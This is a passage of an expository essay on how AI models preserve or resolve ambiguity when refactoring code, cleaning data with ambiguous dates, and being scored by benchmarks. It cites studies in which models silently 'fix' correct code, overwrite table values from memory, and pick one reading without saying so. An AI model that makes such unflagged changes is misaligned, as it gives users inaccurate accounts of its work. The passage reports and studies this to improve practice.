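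Many of the remaining failures involved rare cases. One rewrite of network-address code passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks but broke some obscure rules. An agent could easily mistake such rules for clutter. The scoring covered only the code, so an agent got no credit for reporting a doubt.

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu et al., 2026) tested slightly older agents on 170 real refactorings, which changed 11.5 files on average. The best agent, GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of them. Agents usually failed because they changed the central code but missed other places that needed the same change. The researchers had rewritten every task description to remove ambiguity, partly because the original notes were often as short as "refactor auth module". This makes the scoring fairer, but it also means the benchmark doesn't test how agents handle unclear intent.

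Test results help models correct their mistakes. In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) refactored Java code with StarCoder2, an older open model, and 68.4% of the results passed their tests. Automatic repairs to syntax and missing imports raised this to 80.3%, and up to ten rounds of repair guided by the test failures raised it to 93.4%. But the same tests guided the repairs and measured the result, so some of the repaired code may still behave differently in ways the tests don't cover. For example, if no test covers day 30, a model could change the day-30 fee and still pass every test.

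### Keeping the behaviour and listing the doubts

A safer procedure has four steps.

Before editing, the model writes characterisation tests, which record what the code does now, including at boundaries and for odd inputs. The model gets the expected values by running the original code, so the late-fee test expects 0 at day 30 whatever the code's comment implies. The test's name or a comment in the test should show that it only records existing behaviour. Otherwise someone may later read it as proof that the company meant to charge nothing on day 30, when the intent is still unclear.

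The model changes only the structure of the code, working in small steps and rerunning the tests after each one. It doesn't change names, types or errors that callers can see unless the user asked it to. Differential fuzzing of the old and new versions can then reveal changes that the tests missed.

A model should list suspected bugs separately, giving for each the location, what the code does, why that might be wrong, and an input that shows the difference. The entry for the late fee could read: "`late_fee` charges nothing at exactly 30 days, but its comment reads '30 days or more'. I left this unchanged. If the comment is right, `>` should be `>=`."

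**Confirmed bugs should be fixed in a separate change.** If the user agrees, the model changes only the condition and the one test that recorded the old result, so a reviewer can see exactly what is different. Coding agents often don't separate their work this way. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 36.6% of their refactorings were in sets of changes whose descriptions didn't mention refactoring, and recommends keeping cleanup separate from changes in behaviour.

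A second model can help with the checking. GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of the 226 bugs that Gheyi and colleagues collected, but 185 of those bugs stopped the program from compiling, so a compiler would catch them anyway. The researchers had also removed all comments from the programs, so the result doesn't show whether a model would notice a conflict like the one over day 30.

In a chat where the model can't run anything, it can write the tests for the user to run. It shouldn't fill in expected values it is unsure of, and it should be more reluctant to make optional changes.

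### When users want the bug fixed

One objection is that hardly anyone who asks a model to clean up code wants to keep its bugs. A good human programmer who found a wrong condition might just correct it. A list of suspected bugs gives the user more work, and a user who can't program may not know what to do with it.

This is convincing for plain errors. If a function always crashes because of a misspelled variable name, the correction is obvious, and the model can make it and mention it. It is also convincing when the user asked for bug fixes as well as tidier code, or when the contract in the same project clearly states that the fee starts on day 30.

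It is weaker when the evidence is only a mismatch or an odd-looking line, because models are unreliable at identifying bugs. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) studied models that repeatedly tried to repair programs. They were too quick to find bugs and broke correct programs, while only a minority of the faulty programs passed their tests in the end. Those models had instructions to fix bugs, so models that are only refactoring may do less damage. In the WordPress study, though, all five models broke at least three times as many files as they fixed.

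The two possible errors also have different consequences. If the model keeps a real bug and reports it, the company keeps charging the same amounts until someone answers. If the model "fixes" correct code without mentioning it, customers get wrong bills, and whoever investigates may rule out a change described as a cleanup. Reporting the fix makes it much less risky, though it still goes live if nobody reads the note. The same concern underlies developers' guidance on unrequested changes.

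A model can report its doubt without burdening the user much. The user doesn't have to understand `>` and `>=` to answer "Should a customer who is exactly 30 days late pay the fee?"

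## Cleaning data with uncertain values

A program already behaves in one definite way, so a model refactoring it can keep that behaviour and report any doubts about it. A model cleaning a spreadsheet often has to change the values themselves, because software can't sort or subtract dates until each one is converted to a specific day. But the model can almost always keep the original values in an extra column.

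### How often a date has two readings

Suppose a column gives dates as two numbers and a year, like 03/04/2025. If either number is above 12, it must be the day, which settles 221 of the 365 dates in a year. Another 12 dates, such as 05/05, mean the same day in either order. The remaining 132 (36%) have two different readings.

In a long column of dates that share one format, the order of day and month is usually clear, because a single entry like 27/03/2025 shows that the day comes first throughout. If the dates are spread evenly over the year, the chance that none of five dates has a day above 12 is about 1%, and for ten dates it is about 1 in 11,000. But the model has to look at the whole column. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) gives models rules for reading messy tables, including one to inspect every distinct pattern before writing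 code to convert the values.

A date column with no day above 12 can be read as either day/month or month/day. For example, if a tenant pays rent on the first of each month, a year of payments written day first runs from 01/01 to 01/12, which could also be the first twelve days of January. Here the monthly reading makes more sense, since hardly anyone pays rent daily.

Columns merged from two sources are harder, because a date with only one possible reading doesn't show how to read the others. For example, a column might contain 1,000 delivery dates, 600 from a British supplier and 400 from an American one, with nothing to show which is which. About 362 of them will have two readings. If a model decides that the column is day-first, because most of the clear entries are, about 242 American dates will fail to convert because their day number is above 12 and can't be a month. Another 145 will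 convert to the wrong day. If the model then retries the failures as month-first, they will all convert, leaving the 145 wrong dates in the column with no error messages.

Real datasets sometimes mix date formats. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) used quotations from Wikiquote, where volunteers can enter dates in any format, and found both "27/09/2018" and "09/27/2018". A model that encounters both orders in one column should stop treating the column as having a single format.

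A column naming the supplier would solve most of the problem, because the model could work out each supplier's date format separately. A model that merges files should therefore convert the dates first or keep a label for the source. Other columns can also rule out some readings of a date, since a delivery can't come before its order.

Numbers can be ambiguous in the same way. "1.250" means one and a quarter in Britain and one thousand two hundred and fifty in Germany. The rules in *Understanding Errors* allow a model to strip separators, currency signs and units only when the complete value has only one interpretation.

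### Overwriting a value or keeping it

*Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, describes a tool whose prompts include instructions to convert dates into one year-month-day format. These instructions specify the output format but not the order of day, month and year in the input. The table shows two ways to carry out such an instruction on a merged file.

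| Original | Overwritten | Date, with original kept | Possible dates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27/03/2025 | 2025-03-27 | 2025-03-27 | | Settled |
| 04/13/2025 | 2025-04-13 | 2025-04-13 | | Settled |
| 05/05/2025 | 2025-05-05 | 2025-05-05 | | Settled |
| 03/04/2025 | 2025-04-03 | (blank) | 2025-03-04, 2025-04-03 | Ambiguous |

If the model overwrites the first column with the second, the last date looks as reliable as the others. Alternatively, the model can add three columns and leave the first unchanged. It deliberately leaves a blank for the uncertain date because software will use any date in a date column and ignore the warning beside it. If the user needs a date in every row, the model can fill in the more likely date and keep the flag to show that it was a choice.

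When a whole column shares one doubtful format, a single note is enough, as in the earlier cost comparison.

### What the table can settle

A model can also repair a value from memory. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) tested how much repairs depend on the table and how much on what the model already knows. It used public test tables of real hospitals, films and beers, each with a messy version and a reference version.

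They then replaced the names with fictitious ones, made from English words or meaningless syllables, and left the errors in the same cells. They also made tables from fresh real records with the same kinds of errors. Eight models received the tables 20 rows at a time and listed the cells they would change. The researchers call this method CoRe.

The study sorts errors by how much evidence remains:

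| Type | What the table provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A fixed conversion restores the value | "San Francisco CA" in the city column, with the state column empty |
| Constrained | Candidates or patterns that narrow the choice | Three consecutive years where there should be one |
| Underdetermined | No way to work out the value | "american_ultra" in place of the film's database number, tt3316948 |

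Whether an error is ambiguous depends on how much of the data the model has. An older cleaning program called Baran scored about 0.3 out of 1 on hospital names and locations when it processed 20 rows at a time, and over 0.9 when it had the whole table, where other rows repeated the same hospital's details. A model should therefore search the rest of the file before flagging a value as ambiguous.

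The type also depends on what the user wants. Some films had their running time in hours and minutes. The reference times came from a different website, and the times converted to minutes matched them in only 50 of 105 cases, even though the conversion looks like a reversible repair.

Models could mostly still repair reversible errors when the names were fictitious. GPT-6.1-Sol fixed all 127 city errors in the beer table whether the names were real or fictitious. Of the eight models, only Qwen3.8-Max did significantly worse with syllable names.

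The constrained errors are the closest to ambiguity. In 190 rows, a range of three years replaced the film's year, and the middle year was correct in 167. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the correct year for 91% of the real films, but for only 18% of the films with invented word-based names and 13% of the films with invented syllable-based names, where it mostly chose the first year. The ranges were identical in all three tables, so the model apparently relied on memorized release years for the real films, not on the middle year usually being correct. The prompt didn't specify which year to choose, so keeping all three would have been better for an invented film.

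When the rest of the data doesn't determine the correct value, a model can correct an error only from memory or an outside source. DeepSeek supplied the correct database number for 78 of 190 real films and for none of the invented ones.

Models can also recognise damage they can't repair. The errors in the hospital table mostly replace a letter with "x". With syllable names, DeepSeek scored 0.73 for finding the damaged names and locations but 0.16 for repairing them. Given how the study calculates these scores, they imply that about four in five of the damaged cells DeepSeek edited ended up with another wrong value. A reader can see that a stray "x" is an error, but a wrong replacement may look correct.

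Sometimes the batch contained enough evidence to restore a damaged name, but most models missed it. The syllable names used only 24 syllables, all of which appeared in every batch, so 95 of the damaged names could be restored. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of them, while the other three commercial models restored 8–12 each. Those 95 names weren't ambiguous, although a weaker model might reasonably have flagged them.

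The models could reply only with a row, a column and a new value. They could leave a cell unchanged but couldn't record two possible values for it, so the study can't show how often they would have marked a value as uncertain.

### When the table contradicts what the model knows

A familiar name can also lead a model to change a value it should keep. Yang and colleagues tested this by assigning the wrong directors to well-known films. One row listed Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken* (2008), which Pierre Morel directed. The researchers counted how often each model replaced the assigned director with the real one, using only films whose directors that model could name when asked separately.

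The standard prompt asked models to clean the table and preserve correct cells. A second prompt told them to favour evidence in the table over their knowledge of the world. The first four models below are the commercial ones.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to trust the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
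| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37 of 53 | 32 of 53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 of 55 | 35 of 55 |

The commercial models changed 68–100% of the directors' names under the standard prompt and 0–40% when told to trust the table. When the same rows had invented film titles, none of the models' edits matched the real director, which shows that the familiar titles had caused the changes.

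The standard-prompt results aren't clearly mistakes. Someone tidying a film catalogue would probably want Morel, and the prompt didn't specify whether "correct" meant true or faithful to the table. But in a table of students' quiz answers, or of a film club's dream pairings, Kubrick is the right entry. The column heading "Director" doesn't distinguish these cases, so the user has to state which source has priority.

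An explicit instruction helps a great deal with some models and very little with others. Qwen3.8-Max still changed 23 director entries despite one, so the user also needs a list of every changed cell, which a short program can produce by comparing the two files. A better instruction might be to keep the table's values and list any that conflict with what the model learned in training. That would carry both possibilities forward, though the study didn't test it.

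The problem depends on the fact as well as the model. Under the standard prompt, models changed the assigned cities of at most 4% of the hospitals and 14% of the breweries they knew. The commercial models ran with reasoning turned off or set low, and the study didn't include Claude or Gemini, so other models and settings may give different results.

### A reference that scrambles dates

Rayyan is a widely used test table of 1,000 biomedical articles. Its reference version is supposed to contain the correct values, but Yang and colleagues found that all 722 of its date repairs rearrange month/day/year into day/year/month. For example, "1/1/13" becomes "1/13/01". By the same rule, "4/3/13", or April 3, 2013, would become "3/13/04", which an American would read as March 13, 2004.

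The researchers checked a sample of the dates against PubMed, a database of medical articles, and found matching titles for 44. The supposedly dirty date had the right publication year in 42 of those cases, and the reference date had it in one.

Other columns have similar damage. One journal's serial number, 0003-3022, appears in the messy version as "Mar-22", presumably because a spreadsheet converted it to a date. DeepSeek restored the number and got no credit, because the reference answer is "22-Mar".

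A cleaner can still score well on this table by learning the conversion. *TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models study some hand-corrected rows and write a program to clean the rest. The paper reports that the system made no false changes on Rayyan and had an overall score of 0.92 out of 1. Yang and colleagues rescored the system's saved output under their own rules and got 0.71. Of the 461 repairs that earned credit, 434 (94%) reproduced the scrambled dates.

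TabClean sensibly requires its programs to leave ambiguous values unchanged, and to change a value only when they have evidence that it is wrong and evidence for the correction. But the hand-corrected rows count as evidence, and the 150 for Rayyan presumably contain the same conversion. A cautious rule gives little protection when the trusted examples are wrong, which is one way faulty reference answers can mislead a benchmark's users.

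### Cleaning without a clean reference

In ordinary work there is no reference version, and an odd value may be an error or a rare but genuine observation. Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, tested whether extra tools and rules help a model in this situation. For each suspicious value, the model could take one of six actions:

- Repair it, if strong evidence supports the correction.
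- Repair it under a stated assumption, such as a likely unit of measurement.
- Flag it and leave it unchanged.
- Preserve it as a possibly genuine rarity.
- Refer it to a person.
- Reject a proposed repair that lacks support.

The most complete system also kept the original values, logged the evidence for each decision, and made changes only through reversible scripts.

Fadlallah compared seven set-ups on financial, clinical and radiation data, adding 30–33 errors and five unusual but valid values to each dataset. Six set-ups used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, with different tools and controls, and the seventh used fixed checks without a language model.

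The fixed checks detected errors best, with a score of 0.56 out of 1. The model scored 0.01 when it had only the column names and a few sample rows, 0.31 when it also had summary statistics, and 0.40 when it could run code to check values. The most complete system scored 0.42. Only one set-up produced any of the expected corrections, and its average success rate was about 3%.

The most complete system added an explicit policy of cautious repair, but it made no repairs at all. It also made no harmful or unnecessary changes, but neither did the version without the policy. The study therefore gives no clear evidence that the policy made cleaning safer. It also can't show that the policy protected the unusual but valid values, because the system's score of zero on that measure could mean that it never noticed them.

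These results come from one small model, and larger ones may do much better. But they show that a model can avoid harmful changes by changing nothing. A test should therefore include both unambiguous dates like 27/03/2025, which a useful cleaner has to convert, and ambiguous ones like 03/04/2025, which it has to leave unresolved.

### Working with values that stay open

Someone still has to analyse a table that contains open values. Suppose a shop placed three orders on 1 March 2025 and wants to know how long they took to arrive.

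| Order | Delivery date as written | Days to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Desk | 14/03/2025 | 13 |
| Lamp | 03/04/2025 | 3 or 33 |
| Chair | 05/04/2025 | 35 or 64 |

The simplest method is to keep the original value and add a flag, as in the earlier table. This needs no special software, but every later user must decide how to handle the flagged rows. Many will drop them, which can badly distort the results because ambiguous dates always fall in the first 12 days of a month. If a merged column has 1,000 evenly spread dates, about 395 fall in those 12 days, and dropping the ambiguous ones would leave only about 33 of those 395. A chart of the shop's deliveries would then show almost none before the 13th.

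Another method is to *reduce the precision* and record only the part of the date that is certain, which for the lamp is "2025". This is good enough for annual totals but useless for delivery times, and it discards the fact that only two days are possible. Reduced precision works better when part of the date is missing, as with "April 2025". Software may also add the precision back, for example by reading "2025-04" as 1 April. The Wikiquote study did something similar on purpose, using the earliest possible date when a source gave only a year. That may be a reasonable rule for estimating when somebody first said something, but without a flag, later users can't tell these dates from ones the source gave in full.

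*Multiple imputation* fills in the uncertain values several times, each time with a different plausible choice, and runs the same analysis on every completed copy. Statisticians developed it for missing data, but it can also handle ambiguous values. Suppose the lamp and the chair came from different suppliers and both readings of each date are equally likely. Five copies might then give average delivery times of 27, 17, 26.7, 36.7 and 27 days. The combined estimate is the mean of these, 26.9 days, and its variance is

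T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

Here m is the number of copies, W is the average variance within each copy, and B is the variance between the copies' results. If the shop cares only about these three orders, W is 0 because no sampling is involved. B is about 48.4, so T is about 58, which gives a standard error of 7.6 days. A single filled-in table would not show this uncertainty.

Multiple imputation requires the analyst to run the whole analysis several times and estimate how likely each reading is. If those probabilities are wrong, the result will be too. The method also can't determine when the lamp arrived, only how much the doubt affects the average. Filling in the midpoint of the two dates is simpler, but it would date the lamp's arrival to 19 March, which neither reading allows.

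A fourth method is to report only the *answers that hold under every possible repair*. In database research, a repair is a version of the data with every conflict settled in one permissible way. This example has four repairs, one for each combination of readings. If the shop asks which orders took more than 30 days, the chair is a certain answer, the lamp is a possible one, and the desk is ruled out. The average was between 17 and 36.7 days.

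This method needs no probabilities, but it treats an unlikely reading the same as a likely one, so it may leave very few certain answers. Its answers can also be hard to compute. With 362 independent ambiguous dates there are 2^362 repairs, far too many to check one by one. A program can quickly find the range of an average from each row's lowest and highest values, but for some questions that combine several tables, no known method is always fast.

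Both methods depend on knowing which rows share a date format. If the lamp and the chair came from the same supplier, their dates are either both day-first or both month-first. The average is then either 27 or 26.7 days, so we know it almost exactly, even though we don't know either delivery date. A flag on each row doesn't record that two rows share a format, which is another reason to keep the supplier column.

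### Partial dates in clinical trials

Clinical trials have detailed rules for incomplete dates, because patients often remember only the month or year of an event. The rules keep what the patient reported separate from the data used for analysis.

In training slides, the US National Cancer Institute (2019) told the organisations leading trials to write dates in this record in the international format and not to impute them (fill them in by assumption). A headache that began some time in March 2025 is therefore dated "2025-03", with no day.

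The analysis file can contain a complete date even when the original date is partial. In its nonbinding *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide*, the FDA (2025), which regulates medicines in the US, recommends that companies fill in partial dates only where the statistical plan requires it. Companies should flag each filled-in date, explain the method, and include the original text date so that reviewers can trace the change.

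The FDA has a similar recommendation for animal studies when a drug's concentration is too low to measure. The record should contain a code for "below the limit" and leave the numeric field blank. If the company substituted a number to calculate an average, that number should go in a separate field.

PHUSE's *Imputing Partial Dates*, from an association of people who work with clinical data, gives example rules for filling in the start of a side effect or of another medicine:

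- If the day is missing, use the first of the month. If that is the month of the first dose of the trial drug, use the date of the first dose.
- If the day and month are missing, use 1 January. If that is the year of the first dose, again use the date of the first dose.
- If the whole date is missing, use the date of the first dose, unless the end date suggests an earlier start.

If the patient with the headache took the first dose on 14 March, the analysis file will therefore give 14 March as the date the headache started. Using 1 March would put the headache before the treatment and could hide a side effect. The rule is designed to favour the more worrying reading, which is sensible in a safety analysis but would bias a study of how long headaches last, so PHUSE advises against calculating durations from imputed dates.

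The harm a wrong date can do varies within a single trial. According to PHUSE, being a month off probably doesn't matter for the date of a childhood disease. But if the missing date is when a patient stopped taking an earlier, long-lasting medicine, the same error could affect how researchers interpret the new drug's results. PHUSE also points out that electronic forms can check dates as people enter them, which prevents many of these problems.

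A model can use the same two-layer design in an ordinary spreadsheet, with one sheet that records the source and another that contains the assumptions for a particular analysis.

### A notation for uncertain dates

There is also an international notation for writing an uncertain date in a single field. The Library of Congress' *Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF) Specification* (2019) defines it, and its features for uncertain dates are part of the standard ISO 8601-2. These are the most useful forms:

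| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2025-04 | April 2025 |
| 2025-04-XX | An unspecified day in April 2025 |
| 2025-04-03? | Possibly 3 April 2025 |
| 2025-04~ | Approximately April 2025 |
| [2025-03-04,2025-04-03] | Either 4 March or 3 April 2025 |
| 2025-03-04/2025-04-03 | The period from 4 March to 3 April 2025 |

The square brackets are right for the lamp because a question mark would omit the other date, and a slash would mean that the delivery lasted a month.

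Few people seem to use the brackets. The University of North Texas Libraries found them in only four of more than 375,000 valid dates in its digital collections. Perhaps few of those dates had a short list of alternatives, or cataloguers didn't know about the notation. Even a reference page from Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, swaps the meanings of "?" and "~".

Ordinary date columns generally don't accept these forms. The Library of Congress' *Extended Date Time Format* page lists add-on software that can read them, so an analyst may have to install something before sorting the file. Datafix (2020), a site about auditing data, recommends keeping doubts out of the date field, for example by recording "1998-05" there and writing "The year is uncertain" in a separate notes field. For most spreadsheets, two ordinary date columns with one reading in each will be easier to use than the brackets,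 as long as the headings make clear that only one reading is right.

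## Measuring whether ambiguity was carried forward

Most benchmarks score a model by comparing its output with one reference answer. This works when the source material has one reading, but when it has two, the score can't distinguish a model that noticed both from one that made a lucky guess.

### One reference answer

The sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected" doesn't show whose proposal it was. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) point out in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a human translator may have picked one man when writing the reference translation. If the reference makes it Mohan's proposal, a translation that does the same will match it, while a more faithful translation that leaves the question open won't.

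Some newer automatic scores also use the source text, but it often has little effect on the result. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. With COMET, a widely used score, replacing the reference changed the result more than ten times as much as replacing the source did. For German to English, the average fell from 0.89 to 0.85 with the wrong source and to 0.43 with the wrong reference. A score that barely changes when the source sentence is wrong is unlikely to detect that a translation has lost one of the source's readings. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) adds that common translation scores measure overall quality, not whether a particular phrase keeps its double meaning.

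*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) found the same problem in BIRD, a standard test of turning questions into database queries. One question is "Who is the tallest superhero?" Two heroes tie, but BIRD's reference query returns only one. On 79 questions with two valid readings, four models answered 25% correctly by BIRD's standard and 57% when either reading counted.

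The expected reading also depends on who wrote the question. When a question asks for an extreme value such as the tallest, BIRD's references return a single row more than 90% of the time. The references for two older question sets, now part of another benchmark, do so in only 21 of 247 cases. References can also be plainly wrong, like Rayyan's scrambled dates.

Accepting either reading makes a score fairer, but a silent guess still earns full marks.

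### Word error rate and honest blanks

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) describes how the usual score for speech recognition works. Software lines up the transcript with the correct text using as few edits as possible. It then counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct text

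Suppose a doctor says "The patient should take fifteen milligrams every morning with food", which is ten words, but mumbles the number.

| What the transcript has for the number | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| fifteen | None | 0% |
| fifty | One substitution | 10% |
| (nothing) | One deletion | 10% |
| [unintelligible] | One substitution | 10% |
| fifteen or fifty | Two insertions | 20% |

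The last version gives a pharmacist the most useful information about the recording but gets the worst score. Writing "[unintelligible]" scores the same as writing the wrong dose. A recogniser that picked one of the two numbers at random would average 5%, a better score than one that always marked the number as unclear.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, propose a score that penalizes a blank less than an error. It takes the number of correct words, subtracts 1 for each ordinary error and about 0.51 for each word that a blank replaces, and divides the result by the length of the correct text. In the example, the right number scores 1, the wrong number 0.8 and a blank 0.85.

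This scoring still rewards guessing. A recogniser that guesses between two equally likely numbers scores 0.9 on average, which is higher than the score for the blank. With these weights, guessing scores higher than leaving a blank whenever the guess has more than about a 25% chance of being right. The penalty for a wrong word would have to be more than 2, instead of 1, for a blank to score higher than a coin toss.

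The weight for blanks came from 980 preferences given by 42 listeners. They saw the correct transcript and chose which of two others they considered more reliable. One contained errors, and the other replaced those errors and a few correct words with blanks. The weight therefore reflects what people prefer when they already know what the speaker said, not which transcript would help them give the right dose. Huang and colleagues say the weight should suit the application, and a prescription presumably needs a different one from a podcast.

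Giving too much credit for blanks instead rewards systems for declining too often. *SURE-Tagger* (2026) describes a test that gives audio-labeling systems half credit for declining to answer. A system that always declines scores 50%, so the results need to show separately how often each system declined.

### Pairing ambiguous items with clear ones

A better test pairs each ambiguous item with a nearly identical clear one. The ambiguous items show whether a model keeps a second reading, and the clear ones show whether it invents one. The same design works for all four kinds of work:

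| Work | Ambiguous item | Clear twin |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | "I saw the man with a telescope" | "I saw the man with a beard" |
| Transcription | A mumbled dose that could be "fifteen" or "fifty" | The same sentence with the number spoken clearly |
| Refactoring | The comment "65 and over" above `age > 65` | The comment "over 65" above `age > 65` |
| Data cleaning | 03/04/2025 from an unknown supplier | 03/04/2025 beside a column that gives the date format |

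Ideally, each ambiguous item comes with an unambiguous version for every reading. Xu and colleagues built 204 such sets for database requests. In one set, the ambiguous request asks for the average rental price per day of some films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental length gives $1.50. The set's other two requests each specify one of these calculations.

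The specific versions of the ambiguous requests help explain why a reading is missing from an answer. Two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol) answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly, depending on the model. But when a model could do both calculations, it returned both for the ambiguous request in only 15–58% of cases, although its instructions were to state any assumption the request didn't settle and to give queries for other interpretations. So most of the missing readings were ones the model could compute but didn't report. The models almost never raised the choice when the wording had settled it.

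These requests are ambiguous instructions, but the design should also work for ambiguous source material. If a model can translate "I saw the man who had a telescope" into Turkish but never offers that reading when translating the ambiguous original, the omission isn't due to an inability to express it in Turkish.

The clear items should include some that look odd, such as FaithC4's scrambled words, which a model only has to copy. They should also need real work, so that a model can't pass by returning every file unchanged.

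### Asking a reader who sees only the output

To score an item, someone who hasn't seen the source reads the output and answers two questions. The first is open, such as "Could anything here mean something else?" For the second, the reader ticks every reading that the output permits from a list that includes one the source doesn't allow. The open question has to come first because the list reveals the ambiguity.

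The two answers can differ. Given a list of possible readings, a French reader would probably tick both for "J'ai vu l'homme avec un télescope", but might not notice the ambiguity without the list. A reader given a vague note such as "some phrases were unclear" can know that something is ambiguous but not tick both readings.

Existing studies contain parts of this design. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), people read an English translation and chose which of two images matched the Spanish original. For the telescope sentence, they could also choose both. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) scores translations of sign language with multiple-choice questions that include the option "not stated". It discards any question for which the reference supports more than one answer, but a test of ambiguity needs those questions.

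For code, someone also has to compare the old and new behaviour, for example by differential fuzzing, because changing a late fee is still wrong even if there is a note about the fee.

The results should keep at least five outcomes separate:

| Outcome | What the reader finds | Example from data cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Silent resolution | One reading and no sign of another | 03/04/2025 becomes 2025-04-03 |
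| Marked choice | One reading, with a note that the model made a choice | 2025-04-03, "read as day first" |
| Carrying forward | Every reading that the source allowed | 2025-03-04 and 2025-04-03 in two labelled columns |
| Over-flagging | A warning about something the evidence settles | "27/03/2025 could be read two ways" |
| Newly added ambiguity | A reading that the source ruled out | "3 April 2025" becomes 03/04/25 |

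Asking a question is a sixth outcome, and output that fits none of the readings is an ordinary error. A note that names both readings also carries the ambiguity forward, so it helps to count how many marked choices have one. In Xu and colleagues' tests, even when a model named the open choice and could do both calculations, it returned only one of them in 10–65% of cases.

### Comparing two models

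Suppose a test has 100 ambiguous and 100 clear items. Model A keeps 20 of the ambiguities, always with a flag, and wrongly flags 2 clear items. Model B keeps 90 and wrongly flags 60. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 real inputs, 50 of them ambiguous, if both models behaved as they did in the test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguities kept | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Clear inputs flagged | 19 of 950 | 570 of 950 |
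| Total flags | 29 | 615 |
| Share of flags that are right | 34% | 7% |

B looks far better than A if we count only the ambiguities that a model keeps, but it also raises far more false alarms. Combining the two measures into one accuracy figure doesn't solve this problem. On the test, A is right on 59% of items and B on 65%. On the real inputs, A is right on 94% and B on about 43%, but a model that never flags anything is right on 95%.

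The choice between A and B depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. B loses 5 real ambiguities where A loses 40, but it raises 551 more false alarms. If all false alarms are equally harmful, B is better only when a lost ambiguity does more than about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm. A lost ambiguity could easily be that harmful in a prescription, but probably not in a party invitation. If half of the inputs were ambiguous, B would be better even when a lost ambiguity did slightly less harm than a false alarm.

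A published test can therefore give both rates, but users also need to know how common ambiguity is in their own material, which they can estimate by checking a random sample. In BIRD, Xu and colleagues found that about one question in ten has a different answer when it is read another way, counting only the kinds of readings they checked.

A hundred clear items are also too few. If a model wrongly flags 2 of 100, its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 7%. That would mean about 5 to 67 false alarms in 950 clear inputs, so the share of A's flags that are correct could be from 13% to 66%. Since most real inputs are clear, a good test needs many more clear items than ambiguous ones.

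### Measuring uncertainty across many translations

Researchers can measure how much a model's outputs vary instead of judging single outputs. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used this approach to study gender in translation. They argue that an unbiased model's translations should vary more when the English source doesn't specify someone's gender than when a pronoun does.

They drew 128 translations of each sentence at random, excluding very unlikely words. One way to measure the variation is semantic entropy. A program groups the translations by meaning and calculates

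H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of translations in each group. If all the translations mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split evenly into two groups, H is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). The relative entropy then compares the clear sentence with the ambiguous one:

ΔH = (H_clear − H_ambiguous) / (½ × (H_clear + H_ambiguous))

A negative value means that the model varies more when the gender is open, as it should. Here are two calculations for the sentence about a mechanic who called someone, grouping the translations only by the mechanic's gender:

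| | Feminine when the English has "she" | Feminine when it has "they" | H_clear | H_ambiguous | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented good model | 120 of 128 | 64 of 128 | 0.23 | 0.69 | −0.99 |
| OPUS-MT, into Spanish | 43 of 128 | 0 of 128 | 0.64 | 0 | 2 |

The second row uses real counts from OPUS-MT, a freely available translation system. It made the mechanic male in two thirds of its translations even when the English pronoun was "she", and in all of them when the pronoun was "they". Its score of 2 is the worst possible.

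The study's main results use a finer version of entropy, which rates how similar two translations are from 0 to 1 instead of sorting them into groups. This version can detect a feminine verb after a masculine noun, as in some of the Russian translations. To check it, the researchers used WinoMT sentences with a clear gender and measured how much more likely each model was to produce the correct gender than the wrong one. The results correlated strongly with ordinary gender accuracy (0.84, ignoring the sign). The same check on mGeNTE showed no significant relationship, which the researchers attribute partly to its "incorrect" translations being gender-neutral rather than wrong.

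They tested OPUS-MT, a version of it with some gender associations removed, Facebook's M2M100, and Tower+ 9B, a newer language model that specialises in translation. The table gives WinoMT results for three of them. Some of the printed ΔH values don't follow the formula, so the values in the table are calculated from the published entropies.

| Translation into | OPUS-MT: accuracy | ΔH | M2M100: accuracy | ΔH | Tower+: accuracy | ΔH |
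|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68% | 0.09 | 71% | 0.21 | 87% | −0.09 |
| French | 64% | 0.22 | 62% | 0.15 | 76% | −0.24 |
| Ukrainian | 45% | −0.10 | 48% | −0.11 | 58% | −0.16 |
| Russian | 49% | −0.07 | 48% | −0.22 | 51% | −0.14 |

Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't track appropriate uncertainty. OPUS-MT and M2M100 were more accurate in Spanish and French than in Ukrainian and Russian, but Spanish and French were also the only languages in which they varied less when the gender was ambiguous than when it was clear. Tower+ is partial evidence against the conclusion, since it was the most accurate model in every language and always varied more on ambiguous sentences. With so few models, the evidence shows only that high accuracy doesn't guarantee appropriate uncertainty, and the two may still be related.

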